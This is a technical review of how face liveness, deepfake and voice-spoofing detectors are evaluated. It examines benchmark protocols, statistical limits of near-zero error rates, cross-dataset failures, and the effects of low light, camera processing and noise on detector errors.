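Neural networks then became the main approach. Auxiliary (2018) learned to estimate depth as well as to label faces, since a printed face is flat. NAS-FAS (2020) used a network design found by automated search, and PatchNet (2022) classified small patches of the face. *Liveness Score-Based Regression Neural Networks for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Kwak, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDLE, which swaps rectangles between live and fake images and trains a network to estimate how much of the result is live. *Leveraging Intermediate Features of Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng,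 Ito and colleagues, 2025) took features from a middle layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| System | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 | Protocol 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIANT (2017) | 6.9% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| Auxiliary (2018) | 1.6% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| NAS-FAS (2020) | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| PatchNet (2022) | 0% | 1.2% | 1.18% | 2.9% |
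| PDLE (2023) | 0% | 1.2% | 0.96% | 0.63% |
| Vision transformer (2025) | 0.71% | 0.54% | 0.59% | 2.54% |

Of the single changes, the new session hurt GRADIANT's system the most, but it was the easiest for every neural network in the table except the vision transformer. Protocol 4 stayed difficult for longer, perhaps partly because its training set has only 600 videos, compared with 1,080 to 1,500 in the other protocols.

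More recently, Khan reported an ACER of 0.42% on OULU-NPU under what Khan calls the "complete protocol". This protocol uses different people for training and testing, but Khan doesn't mention withholding a session, phone or attack device, so the result isn't comparable with any column in the table.

### Why near-zero error doesn't establish robustness

Protocol 1 tests one new session. The detector has trained on all six phones, both printers and both displays, and the same team recorded everything using the same procedure. Only the light and background are new, and the background hardly affects PDLE or the vision transformer because both crop the image to the face. An ACER of zero therefore mainly shows that a detector worked under one new kind of lighting, with equipment it had trained on.

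The number of rooms matters more here than the number of videos. A detector that failed in half of all rooms would have a 50% chance of passing a test in one randomly chosen room. It would have to pass in all of 29 randomly chosen rooms for researchers to be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 10% of rooms.

The 120 live videos in the protocol 1 test also show only 20 people, six times each. If the videos were independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true BPCER of up to about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. But if a detector tends to reject the same people every time, perhaps because of their glasses or skin tone, the relevant result is zero errors among 20 people, and the upper limit is about 14% of people.

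Small differences between detectors mean little on such a test. One wrongly rejected live video in protocol 1 adds 0.42 percentage points to the ACER. A single missed attack out of 240 would produce NAS-FAS's 0.2%. In protocol 4, each phone's test has only 20 live videos, so rejecting one adds 2.5 points to the ACER for that phone and 0.42 to the six-phone average. PDLE's average of 0.63% equals about one and a half such errors across all six phones. Its standard deviation, 1.04 points, is larger than its mean, so the errors came from only some of the phones.

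Researchers have also had years to tune their methods to the test set. The 2017 teams received the test videos without labels and had two weeks to return their scores. Today, anyone with the dataset can compare several versions of a detector on the test set and publish the best one. Feng and colleagues chose which layer of the transformer to use by comparing the ACER of eight options on protocol 4, then reported their final result on the same protocol. They compared training methods in a similar way, and their transformer's ACER fell from 15.25% in its plain form to 2.54%. Much of that improvement may be real, but this test can't show how much would remain on fresh recordings.

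Their threshold may not have been fixed in advance either. They set it where the two error rates are equal but don't specify a development set. In the hardest test on SiW, another face dataset, their APCER and BPCER differ by only 0.01 percentage points, which would be very unlikely unless the threshold came from the test scores. If it did, their OULU-NPU results are close to EERs and would not show a score shift.

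### Training on some datasets and testing on another

A harder test uses a dataset that the detector was not trained on. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the usual version, in which researchers train on three of four datasets (OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD) and test on the fourth, holding out each in turn. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* uses a stricter version with the same four datasets, training on only one at a time.

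Kwak and colleagues trained PDLE on three datasets at a time and tested it on the fourth. Its HTER was 11.42% on OULU-NPU, 5.41% on MSU-MFSD, 8.62% on Replay-Attack and 10.05% on CASIA-FASD. When PDLE was trained on one part of OULU-NPU and tested on the rest, its ACER was between 0% and 1.2%. At any one threshold, HTER can't be higher than an ACER based on the worst attack type, so the difference in measures doesn't explain the higher error on OULU-NPU when PDLE was trained on the other datasets.

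All four datasets contain prints and screen replays, so the increase can't come from an entirely new kind of attack. But the other three are older and smaller than OULU-NPU, and their images are poorer and come from fewer phones. These differences may account for some of the errors.

The gap remained in late 2026. In *DINOFAS*, Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns what live faces have in common and classifies anything far from that pattern as an attack. Its average HTER over the same four tests was 9.09%, close to PDLE's 8.9%. When the team trained it only on SynthASpoof, a synthetic dataset, the average rose to 21.41%.

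### GRAD-GPAD

Costa-Pazo and colleagues describe GRAD-GPAD, a software framework that pools ten face datasets and labels every video by attack type, camera type, lighting and face size. A researcher can then withhold one category, such as one camera type, across all the datasets, instead of withholding a whole dataset and guessing which of its features caused the errors.

The team tested two detectors with hand-designed features. One measures colour texture, using nearly 20,000 numbers per image. The other uses 139 measures of image quality, on the theory that photographing a photograph lowers its quality. Both work on faces rescaled to 64 × 64 pixels, and the team set the threshold using development data that exclude the withheld category.

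| Withheld for testing | Colour: HTER | Colour: ACER | Quality: HTER | Quality: ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.33% | 10.22% | 17.03% | 25.25% |
| Digital cameras | 7.42% | 16.26% | 24.85% | 52.27% |
| Webcams | 12.16% | 31.90% | 28.55% | 53.57% |
| Phones and tablets | 9.08% | 12.30% | 21.11% | 25.76% |
| Large faces | 8.33% | 15.81% | 24.48% | 51.86% |
| Small faces | 25.47% | 29.62% | 29.98% | 48.79% |
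| Adverse conditions | 41.13% | 45.43% | 36.62% | 40.48% |
| Optimal conditions | 34.37% | 55.12% | 45.50% | 66.06% |

(ACER is often far above HTER because it uses the worst attack type, while HTER pools them all.)

Both detectors performed worst on webcams. Costa-Pazo and colleagues attribute this to webcams having the worst image quality. That makes sense for detectors that rely on fine texture and sharpness, which a poor camera reduces.

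The face-size results partly support this explanation. A face counts as small if the eyes are fewer than 120 pixels apart in the image and large if they are more than 240 pixels apart. The colour detector rejected 47% of live people with small faces when it was trained on medium and large ones, but only 4% of those with large faces when it was trained on small and medium ones.

The pattern of errors was different for webcams, though. When they were held out, the colour detector rejected 15% of live people and missed 49% of the worst type of attack, compared with 12% for small faces. Low resolution alone would not obviously cause both patterns. Holding out webcams also removes most or all of the recordings in some datasets, such as Replay-Attack, along with their rooms, people and attack devices, so the test changes much more than the camera.

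The colour detector's ACER was 12.30% on unfamiliar phones and tablets and 15.81% on unfamiliar large faces. It rose to 39.07% when Costa-Pazo and colleagues withheld both, training on small and medium faces from webcams and digital cameras. They suggest that the smaller training set contributed, which is a common problem with this kind of test because withholding more conditions leaves less training data.

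In the cross-condition test, the detectors trained on good cameras, low- and medium-quality attacks, paper masks, and videos with controlled or unrecorded lighting. They were then tested on poor cameras, high-quality attacks, rigid and silicone masks, and adverse lighting. Both detectors missed more than 70% of the worst attack type. They did no better when trained on the adverse set and tested in optimal conditions, where the colour detector missed 93% of the worst attack type and the quality detector missed 97%.

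Good conditions also caused failures when they were unfamiliar, so difficult conditions are not the whole problem. But this test can't isolate the effect of lighting, because the cameras, masks and attack quality changed at the same time.

### From near-perfect accuracy to chance

*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest drop. The researchers trained four neural networks on individual datasets and tested them on others, keeping the threshold from the training dataset. The networks classified about 99% of images correctly within a dataset, but accuracy across datasets fell to 35–70% in most transfers and averaged 52%. Half the images were live and half were attacks, so guessing would give 50%.

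A new threshold would not have helped much, because the average EER across datasets was 46.5%. The networks had almost completely lost the ability to separate live faces from fake ones. The choice of network made no significant difference.

The 99% figure may be somewhat too high. The team reports keeping each person on one side of the split, but the detailed procedure it gives assigns whole videos at random, which might put different videos of the same person in both the training and test sets. The team also discarded images that failed a check of sharpness, contrast, brightness and blur, then sharpened the rest, so the fall to 52% happened without the worst images.

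They then pooled all five datasets for training, and their best network reached an average accuracy of 99.9% on test images from the same five datasets. This shows that one network can learn all five at once. They describe it as solving the problem of generalisation, but testing whether the network works on a new dataset would have required leaving one out of training.

### What else a new dataset changes

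The five datasets differ in much more than light and cameras.

| Dataset | Camera | Light and background | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DMAD | Kinect depth camera | Controlled | Rigid masks |
| CSMAD | Nikon digital camera | Four lighting set-ups, green background | Silicone masks |
| MSSpoof | Industrial camera, visible and near-infrared | Seven settings for live faces, three for attacks | Black-and-white prints |
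| Replay-Attack | MacBook webcam, 320 × 240 pixels | Office lights on or off | Prints, phone and tablet screens |
| The team's own | Phones, a laptop webcam and online videos | Mostly uncontrolled | Replayed videos |

The lowest accuracy, 34.8%, came from training on 3DMAD and testing on Replay-Attack. A network that has learned to recognise a rigid mask won't necessarily recognise an iPad, even under identical light. The way 3DMAD was recorded may have lowered the accuracy further. Its live faces come from two sessions and all its masks from a third, so a network could do well on 3DMAD by recognising the session.

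Datasets also differ in their participants (3DMAD has only 17), framing, video compression and the instructions participants received. A fall in accuracy between two datasets is the combined effect of all these changes, so attributing it to capture conditions overstates the effect of lighting and cameras.

Unfamiliar attacks can't raise BPCER at a fixed threshold, because it is measured only on live people. Costa-Pazo and colleagues also trained the colour detector on nine datasets at a time and tested it on the tenth. It rejected 3% of live videos in OULU-NPU, 13% in MSU-MFSD, 35% in Replay-Attack and 44% in ROSE-Youtu, a dataset of 20 people filmed with phones and a tablet. With all ten datasets in training, it rejected 7% of live videos overall. The high rates must come from the capture conditions, the people or the recording procedure.

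On OULU-NPU, the same detector missed 72% of attacks of the type it handled worst. Unfamiliar printers and displays could explain this. OULU-NPU's sharp phone videos might also have raised the scores of both live and fake faces, which would fit the unusually low rejection rate for live people. Researchers would need the score distributions or an EER for that test to decide between the two explanations.

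## Lighting and image quality in face detectors

A laboratory can isolate the effect of light, which tests across datasets can't do, by photographing the same people with the same phones and dimming the lamps. Howard and colleagues did this for the US Department of Homeland Security, and most of the nine commercial products they tested rejected more live people in dim light, partly because of how cameras respond to it.

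### How a phone takes a picture in dim light

Light reaches a camera sensor as photons that arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N ÷ √N = √N. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly et al., 2021) describes this variation, called "photon shot noise", as permanent and unavoidable. The electronics add more noise.

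Suppose that at 625 lux, a normal office level, each pixel collects 1,000 photons from a person's cheek. The noise is then about 32 photons. A pore that reflects 5% less light than the skin around it lowers the count by 50, which is enough to show. At 10 lux, with the same exposure, the pixel collects 16 photons and the noise is 4, but the pore lowers the count by less than one.

Phone cameras collect little light. Delbracio and colleagues give the size of a typical phone sensor as 5 × 4 mm, compared with 36 × 24 mm in many professional cameras, and estimate that a phone's small aperture cuts the light it collects by a factor of about 100.

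A phone can brighten a dark picture by amplifying the signal, but this amplifies the noise equally, so details such as pores become no clearer. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. At 10 lux, the exposure would have to increase from 1/60 second to about one second to collect the original 1,000 photons, and few people can hold both a phone and their face still for that long.

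Phones can instead take a rapid burst of short exposures and merge them, as Khalin, Panshin and colleagues describe in *NTIRE 2026 Low-light Enhancement* (2026). Averaging n frames reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so five frames reduce it by a factor of 2.2, but matching the office picture would take more than 60. The software has to line up the frames because hands and heads move between them, and any misalignment leaves blurred or doubled edges.

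Denoising software then smooths out much of the remaining noise, but it also removes fine detail (*Quanta Burst Photography*, 2020). In very low light, the noise isn't purely random, so *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) also models banding and a colour bias.

Uneven light can also make a phone camera lose detail in part of a face. According to Delbracio and colleagues, a typical phone sensor distinguishes about 1,000 brightness levels, compared with 4,000 to 16,000 for a professional camera. If a lamp stands to one side of someone's face, any exposure may either turn the near cheek solid white or lose the far cheek in noise.

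### How the detector's clues change

*Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues, 2026) lists clues that face detectors have used, including fine surface texture, reflections, colour distortion, blur and sensor noise. All of these depend on the lighting as well as on whether the face is real.

Noise adds false texture, and denoising removes real texture. Live skin that a phone has smoothed heavily may look more like a print or a silicone mask. LBP, which did very badly at recognising people across the MAVS sessions, is especially sensitive to noise because it depends on which of two neighbouring pixels is brighter. With the photon counts above, the pixel on the pore would be darker than its neighbour about 87% of the time in office light, but only 56% of the time at 10 lux. Neural networks can combine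 evidence from many pixels, so they should lose less accuracy.

Glossy paper and screens often reflect a lamp as a patch of glare, whereas skin has softer highlights on the nose and forehead. A strong lamp to one side can also put bright patches on a live face. *On the Generalisation Capabilities of Fisher Vector based Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) tested its detector on SiW-M, a dataset with many kinds of attack, and found that most of the live faces the detector wrongly rejected were unevenly lit. The detector classified them as prints or video replays, which have similar irregular bright areas.

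Printers and displays reproduce colours imperfectly, and some detectors look for the resulting tint. But a warm bulb also tints a face. A phone's white balance estimates the lamp's colour and corrects for it. An error in that estimate shifts every colour in the picture.

When a camera films a screen, the two grids of pixels can interfere and produce ripples called moiré patterns. Motion blur and denoising can remove these ripples, which would make a replay harder to detect. A screen also emits its own light, so a replay can be bright in a room where a live face and a printed photograph are nearly black. Darkness may therefore affect live faces and attacks differently, and may make some attacks easier to detect and others harder.

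Depth is harder to judge from an ordinary photograph because a detector has to infer it from shading, such as the shadow under the nose or the gradual darkening towards the ears. Very even frontal light weakens this shading on a live face, and in dim light, image noise hides it. A side lamp strengthens the shading but may leave half the face too dark to use.

Changes like these can shift a detector's scores without mixing up live faces and attacks. *Asymmetric Modality Translation For Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) tested this on WMCA, a face dataset recorded under seven kinds of lighting, by withholding one kind at a time. (Six were usable, because one has no live faces.) The results include the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen live face scores higher than a randomly chosen attack. Guessing gives 50%. Like the EER, AUC doesn't depend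 on a threshold, and if the scores follow bell curves of equal width the two are related by

EER = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(AUC) ÷ √2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

When a detector called MC-PixBiS was tested on visible and infrared images, its ACER ranged from 2.7% to 18.3% depending on which lighting was withheld, while its AUC never fell below 98.6%. At the 18.3% ACER, the AUC was 99.4%, which corresponds to an EER of about 4%. Most of the error therefore came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, which is also the study's explanation. The study's own detector averaged an ACER of 0.8% on these tests, so new lighting doesn't always have this effect. The infrared images, which ordinary selfies don't include, may also have helped separate live faces from attacks.

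### The Homeland Security test

Howard and colleagues recruited 634 paid volunteers in September 2024. Each took selfies with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. Everyone took part in the auto-capture scenario, and about half also took part in the other two.

| Scenario | Light | Who controlled the capture |
|---|---|---|
| Office light | 600–650 lux, cool white (6,100–6,250 K), from high in front | Staff guided the volunteer and reviewed the picture |
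| Low light | 0–20 lux | Staff, as in office light |
| Auto-capture | 600–650 lux, warm white (3,200–3,350 K), more directly in front | An app, with no help from staff |

The nine products came from nine vendors and were all "passive", meaning that they worked from a finished picture and didn't require the person to blink or turn. Each vendor had configured its product for a target BPCER of 1%. The researchers counted a missing answer as a rejection.

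The benchmark, taken from an earlier Homeland Security test, required a product to have a BPCER below 3% on the phone where it performed worst. Seven of the nine products met it in office light, one in low light and four with auto-capture. The full results below give each product's BPCER on the iPhone, Pixel and Galaxy, in that order.

| Product | Low light | Office light | Auto-capture |
|---|---|---|---|
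| A | 5%, 1%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% | 9%, 0%, 1% |
| B | 29%, 31%, 16% | 35%, 25%, 44% | 13%, 24%, 24% |
| C | 66%, 38%, 4% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| D | 1%, 1%, 7% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 5%, 14%, 21% |
| E | 25%, 3%, 1% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 2%, 0%, 0% |
| F | 48%, 26%, 50% | 3%, 2%, 5% | 39%, 33%, 16% |
| G | 1%, 1%, 2% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| H | 3%, 6%, 1% | 1%, 0%, 2% | 8%, 5%, 4% |
| I | 1%, 5%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

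Testing a detector only in good light can miss problems that appear in low light. Product C rejected almost nobody in either well-lit scenario, but in low light it rejected two-thirds of the people who used the iPhone. Product B did badly in all conditions, and on two of the phones it rejected fewer people in low light than in office light.

The averages over all products and phones were 14% in low light, 4% in office light and 8% with auto-capture. The medians were much lower, at 4%, 0% and 2%, because a few products failed very often.

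With roughly 317 people in each of the two staff-guided scenarios, a BPCER of 5% has a 95% margin of error of about ±2.4 percentage points. Products A and I, whose worst low-light result was 5%, might therefore meet the 3% benchmark in a repeat of the test. Sampling error can't explain the results for C, E and F.

Some of the rejections may also have occurred because the product couldn't find a face, which the published BPCER doesn't count separately. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) measured how often commercial services failed to find faces after researchers had artificially degraded the pictures. The error was 12.5% for pictures taken in dim surroundings and 7.8% for those taken in bright ones. Lowering the presentation-attack detector's threshold wouldn't help people whose faces the software never found.

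### What the statistical model adds

Howard and colleagues also fitted a logistic mixed model, which estimates the effect of each scenario while allowing some products and phones to have more errors than others. If p is the probability that a product rejects a live person, the model is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −4.27 + vendor effect + phone effect + scenario effect

The left-hand side is the log-odds of rejection. The scenario effect is 0 for office light, 1.40 for low light and 0.70 for auto-capture. Raising e to the power of each coefficient gives an odds ratio, so compared with office light, low light multiplies the odds of rejection by e^1.40 ≈ 4.1 and auto-capture by e^0.70 ≈ 2.0.

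For a typical product and phone, with both of those effects at zero, the predicted BPCERs are

- office light: 1 ÷ (1 + e^4.27) = 1.4%
- low light: 1 ÷ (1 + e^2.87) = 5.4%
- auto-capture: 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.57) = 2.7%, or 2.8% in the paper, presumably because it used unrounded coefficients

Quadrupling the odds almost quadruples the BPCER only when the BPCER is small. Under the same model, a product that rejected 20% of people in office light would reject about 50% in low light.

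The vendor effects have a variance of 2.46, or a standard deviation of about 1.57. Products within one standard deviation of the typical one have an office-light BPCER of 0.3% to 6.3%. The phone effects have a variance of 1.13, and the corresponding range is 0.5% to 3.9%. The researchers conclude that performance varies almost as much between phones as between vendors. This slightly overstates the variation between phones, since their standard deviation on the model's scale is about two-thirds of the one for vendors, but the phone clearly matters.

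No phone was the worst for every product. In low light, products C and E rejected the most people on the iPhone, D on the Galaxy, and H and I on the Pixel, so the model includes separate phone effects for each product. The test didn't examine the cause, but phones differ in how they expose, merge and denoise dark pictures, and the products may have learned from pictures processed in different ways. A general ranking of phones wouldn't help a bank much, so it would need to test its chosen product on the phones its customers own.

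The model assumes that low light multiplies the odds by the same amount for every product, but the table shows a very large increase for C, a small one for G and a decrease for B on two phones. It also has no term for the volunteers, although all nine products were tested on the same people. Both simplifications probably make the estimates look more certain than they are. The 5.4% figure is a useful summary of the nine products but a poor prediction for any particular one.

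The auto-capture result is harder to interpret than the low-light result. The light was warmer and came from a different direction, so the doubling of the odds can't be attributed to the absence of staff alone. The app also cropped faces differently on the iPhone and the Android phones. Product D rejected 21% of people on the Galaxy with auto-capture but 7% in low light, so something other than darkness must have caused the extra rejections.

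The test didn't combine low light with automatic capture, as happens when someone opens an account alone at night. If the two effects were additive in the model, the typical BPCER would be about 10%. The true figure could be higher, since staff in the low-light scenario lined up each face and asked for another picture when necessary. It could also be lower if an app rejected dark pictures and told the person to find a lamp.

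### Attacks in the dark and looser thresholds

The Homeland Security test's main limit is that it included only live, honest users. It measured how often darkness makes a detector reject real people, but not how often darkness helps an attack succeed. The rise in BPCER could therefore reflect either a shift in scores or a loss of separation between real users and attacks. The low error under unfamiliar lighting in OULU-NPU's protocol 1 doesn't settle this, because that session was not as dark. SOTERIA, a 2024 dataset, includes both low light and attacks.

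Even a pure score shift could reduce security if the operator responds to it. Howard and colleagues point out that nearly all of a service's users are honest, so complaints about rejected customers may push the operator to loosen the detector's threshold. The looser threshold would then apply in good light too.

Suppose that in office light, live scores follow N(2,1) and attack scores follow N(−2,1). A threshold of −0.20 rejects 1.4% of live people (the BPCER) and accepts 3.6% of attacks (the APCER). If low light reduces live scores by 0.59, the BPCER rises to 5.4%, as in the statistical model. The operator can bring it back to 1.4% by lowering the threshold to −0.79, but this roughly triples the APCER in office light, to 11.3%, and an attacker can choose a well-lit room.

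The operator could use the lower threshold only for dark pictures. Attackers could then turn off the lights to get the lower threshold, so this would be safe only if the APCER had been measured in the dark. Asking customers to turn on a lamp avoids the problem for those who have one nearby.

There is considerable pressure to accept more customers. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) describes a Homeland Security evaluation of 3,024 combinations of attack detection, face recognition and document checking. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met both the security and acceptance targets. SAIC, whose laboratory ran the low-light test, also sells testing services. But the low acceptance rate is consistent with a system in which several checks can each reject a customer.

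Another Homeland Security test did include attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive products met the minimum standard for BPCER, but only one, from Paravision, met it for APCER, so a product that accepts nearly every customer may still be weak against attacks. Paravision's product missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of live people. The article gives no separate results for dim light. In an earlier round, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the choice of phone significantly affected both security and convenience. The phone probably matters in dim light too.

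### Smart glasses indoors, outdoors and in cars

A border officer might use smart glasses to photograph people while they walk or sit in a car, so distance, movement and light can all change during one encounter. To study this, Ramachandra and colleagues recorded the SmaGla-FPAD dataset with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It has 225,000 images of 50 live people and 72,000 images of attacks, in which 15 people wore four silicone masks.

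The researchers recorded indoors in a corridor with controlled lighting and outdoors in daylight. In both settings, people walked towards the glasses from about 6 metres away. In the car recordings, also made in daylight, they sat in one of ten types of vehicle, 1 to 2 metres from the glasses. The researchers combined the indoor and outdoor recordings into a "moving" set and compared it with the car set.

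One study tested seven detectors, setting each one's threshold to give an APCER of 1% on validation data and keeping that threshold fixed. The study's own detector, DeCoupPAD-FAS++, learns to separate signs of an attack from image properties such as brightness and blur. It had the lowest ACER in every test.

| Training | Test | BPCER | APCER | ACER | 95% interval for ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
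| Car | Car | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0.11% | 0.00–2.13% |
| Moving | Moving, indoor | 20.59% | 5.15% | 12.87% | 2.43–41.05% |
| Moving | Moving, outdoor | 29.98% | 5.16% | 17.57% | 0.87–74.01% |
| Moving | Moving, both | 24.71% | 5.16% | 14.93% | 1.67–55.72% |
| Moving | Car | 38.37% | 0.04% | 19.20% | 0.00–98.99% |
| Car | Moving | 1.99% | 20.52% | 11.25% | 5.56–20.66% |

The detector failed in opposite ways in the two cross-scenario tests. When trained on moving people and tested in cars, it rejected 38% of live people but caught nearly every mask. When trained in cars and tested on moving people, it accepted almost all live people but missed a fifth of the masks. This pattern suggests that the scores had shifted relative to each fixed threshold, and an EER for each test would help confirm this. Some other detectors failed more completely. MTFAS, for example, rejected every live person in the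 first test and missed every mask in the second.

The intervals are wide because each of the three runs tested only ten live people and one mask. An interval of 0% to 99% gives almost no information about how well the detector would work with other people and masks. Attackers wore wigs and hoodies in every attack recording, so if live participants dressed normally, a detector could have relied on the wigs and hoodies.

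Outdoor light seems to have made the detector reject more live people (30%, compared with 21% indoors), though the intervals are again wide. For all seven detectors, the indoor and outdoor APCERs are within 0.01 percentage points of each other. Different attack images would be very unlikely to produce such close rates, so the researchers probably used the same images for both results. If so, this comparison, like the Homeland Security test, measures only how light affects the results for live people.

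### Face swaps and lip-sync fakes in poor-quality images

Even an injected deepfake, which never passes through the camera, can lose quality when software compresses, shrinks or blurs it. An attacker may do this to hide traces of the forgery. *LITE* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate most deepfake detectors in controlled settings, but several recent tests include degraded images.

The largest of these datasets, AV-Deepfake1M++ (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025), has about 2 million video clips of 7,109 people. The researchers made the fakes by using a language model to change a few words in the transcript of a real video, and other programs to synthesise the new speech, the matching lip movements or both. They then degraded many of the clips. In the training and validation sets, the 15 kinds of visual damage include photon noise, motion blur and changes in brightness and exposure.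 The two test sets have six other kinds, such as missing frames and heavy pixelation.

In a 2025 competition based on the dataset, the best team reached an AUC of 97.83% on the first test set. Xception, an older neural network that the organisers trained as a baseline, reached only 55.09%, which is close to guessing. Xception analyses images, so it may have been unable to detect fakes in which only the sound was false.

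Another baseline, BA-TFD+, tries to find the altered part of a video. Its average precision was 96.30% on an earlier dataset but only 14.01% here, counting a prediction as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the altered part. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of new degradations and new synthesis methods. The people and source videos also changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from poor image quality. The competition also can't show how well these detectors work in darkness, because the test sets don't include the changes in brightness, exposure and photon noise.

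A better way to measure the effect of image quality is to test a detector on the same videos before and after degrading them. *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) did this with a detector that had not trained on degraded videos. The detector caught more than 95% of fakes with little or no added noise, but fewer than 50% with strong noise. Strong blur reduced its overall accuracy to about 60%.

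Newer detectors tolerate more image degradation. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) tested face-swap detectors on Celeb-DF v2 with noise, blur, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five strengths. Its own detector, DISCERN, had an average AUC of 90.93%, even though it was trained without degraded images. Another detector, DFD-FCG, was slightly better under noise, so the best choice depended on the type of degradation.

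*TwinD* (2026) compared six detectors over 19 datasets. The detector it introduces, also called TwinD, had the highest average AUC at almost every level of compression, blur, noise and shrinking. Its lead over the next detector narrowed under noise and shrinking, which it was not trained on, and disappeared at the strongest noise level.

Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, report a competition that tested detectors partly on unfamiliar kinds of image damage. The organisers gave teams 1,000 training images, half of them face swaps, with noise, blur, compression and altered colours. The public test added less common changes, including black-and-white filters and a transparent copy of the image laid over itself. The organisers then tested the top seven entries on a private set with two more kinds of damage and fakes made by another method.

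The winning team's AUC fell only slightly, from 92.18% on the public test to 91.68% on the private test, while the team with the highest public score dropped from 92.34% to 86.91%. If the scores followed bell curves, the winner's private result would correspond to an EER of about 16%, far too high for a bank to rely on, although the organisers had chosen difficult images. The weakest of the 14 listed entries had an AUC of 59.99% on the public test. Both it and the winner used versions of DINOv3, a network pretrained on a huge collection of images, so starting from a powerful network did not guarantee a good result.

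A service with a fixed threshold could make far more errors than one would expect from these AUCs. The report also gives no results for undamaged versions of the test images, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the damage.

*LOGER* (2026) examines the mistakes of the detector that took second place. The fakes it missed typically had heavy noise, severe blur, extreme darkness or no colour, which had destroyed the traces of forgery. The real images it rejected had strong lens flare, colour noise or heavy compression, which resembled those traces.

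Adding noise to a picture only partly reproduces the effect of filming in a dark room. In the *TwinD* test, for example, software drew the noise independently for every pixel and colour. Noise from a phone camera depends on how bright each part of the scene is, may include bands, and has usually been through denoising before the picture reaches a detector. These tests also add noise to the whole picture after the forgery, whereas swapping a face into a video filmed in the dark may leave a clean face in a grainy scene. That mismatch could make the fake easier to detect, so tests with added noise might overstate how hard it is to detect fakes made from dark videos.

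## Background noise in voice detectors

Like the tests on grainy pictures, most research on noisy speech is limited because researchers add the noise by computer after recording. This does let them test a detector on the same recordings with and without the noise.

### Mixing speech and noise at a chosen level

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that follow the sound pressure at the microphone. If s is the speech and n is the noise, the mixture is

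y = s + n

with the two lists added sample by sample. Engineers call n additive noise. This is a good model of a microphone that picks up a voice and an air conditioner at once, because sound pressures add together. It doesn't cover echo, which comes from the speech itself.

The power P of a recording is the average of its squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two powers in decibels:

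SNR = 10 × log₁₀(Pₛ ÷ Pₙ)

At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

Suppose a speech clip has a power of 0.01 and a recording of a café has a power of 0.0025. Mixed as they are, they have an SNR of 6 dB. For an SNR of 10 dB, the noise needs a tenth of the power of the speech, or 0.001. Since power depends on the square of the samples, the researcher multiplies every sample of the café recording by

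√(0.001 ÷ 0.0025) ≈ 0.63

and then adds it to the speech.

Pauses make SNRs harder to compare across papers. Hanilçi, Kinnunen and colleagues (2016), in *Spoofing Detection Goes Noisy*, measured the speech level only while someone was talking. If a researcher instead averages over a whole clip in which a person talks half the time, the measured speech power is half as high. The researcher then adds half as much noise power for the same nominal SNR, so "10 dB" in one paper may be 13 dB in another.

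### What noise hides

Many speech synthesisers end with a vocoder, which generates the waveform. Among other traces, detectors look for the vocoder's small errors, some of which are errors of phase. A vowel consists of many sine waves at multiples of the speaker's pitch, and phase is each wave's position in its cycle. The vocal folds and throat determine how these waves line up in live speech, but a vocoder with a simplified model of the voice may line them up slightly differently.

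Noise at the same frequency as a speech wave changes the phase that a detector measures. If the noise has r times the amplitude of the speech wave, with r below 1, it can shift the measured phase by up to arcsin(r). That is about 6° at an SNR of 20 dB at that frequency and 18° at 10 dB, which may be more than the vocoder's error.

Hanilçi and colleagues tested eight sets of hand-designed features on synthetic and converted speech, training every detector on clean recordings. The set with the lowest EER on clean speech, 0.15%, measured the phase of each wave relative to the wave at the speaker's pitch. Adding white noise (a steady hiss) at 20 dB raised its EER to 37.64%. The researchers suggest it failed because it must first estimate the pitch, which is difficult in noise.

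Other traces are irregularities at high frequencies. Speech usually has little power there, so a hiss that listeners barely notice can cover them.

Detectors differ in which frequencies they use. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, filtered out one frequency band at a time from recordings of speech with background sounds. For a detector based on XLS-R, a neural network pretrained on speech, removing everything below 0.8 kHz raised the EER for fake speech the most, from 21.21% to 32.53%. For one based on Whisper, a speech recognition network, removing the 7.2–8 kHz band had the largest effect. A low rumble might therefore harm the first detector more and a hiss the second, although removing a band is not the same as filling it with noise.

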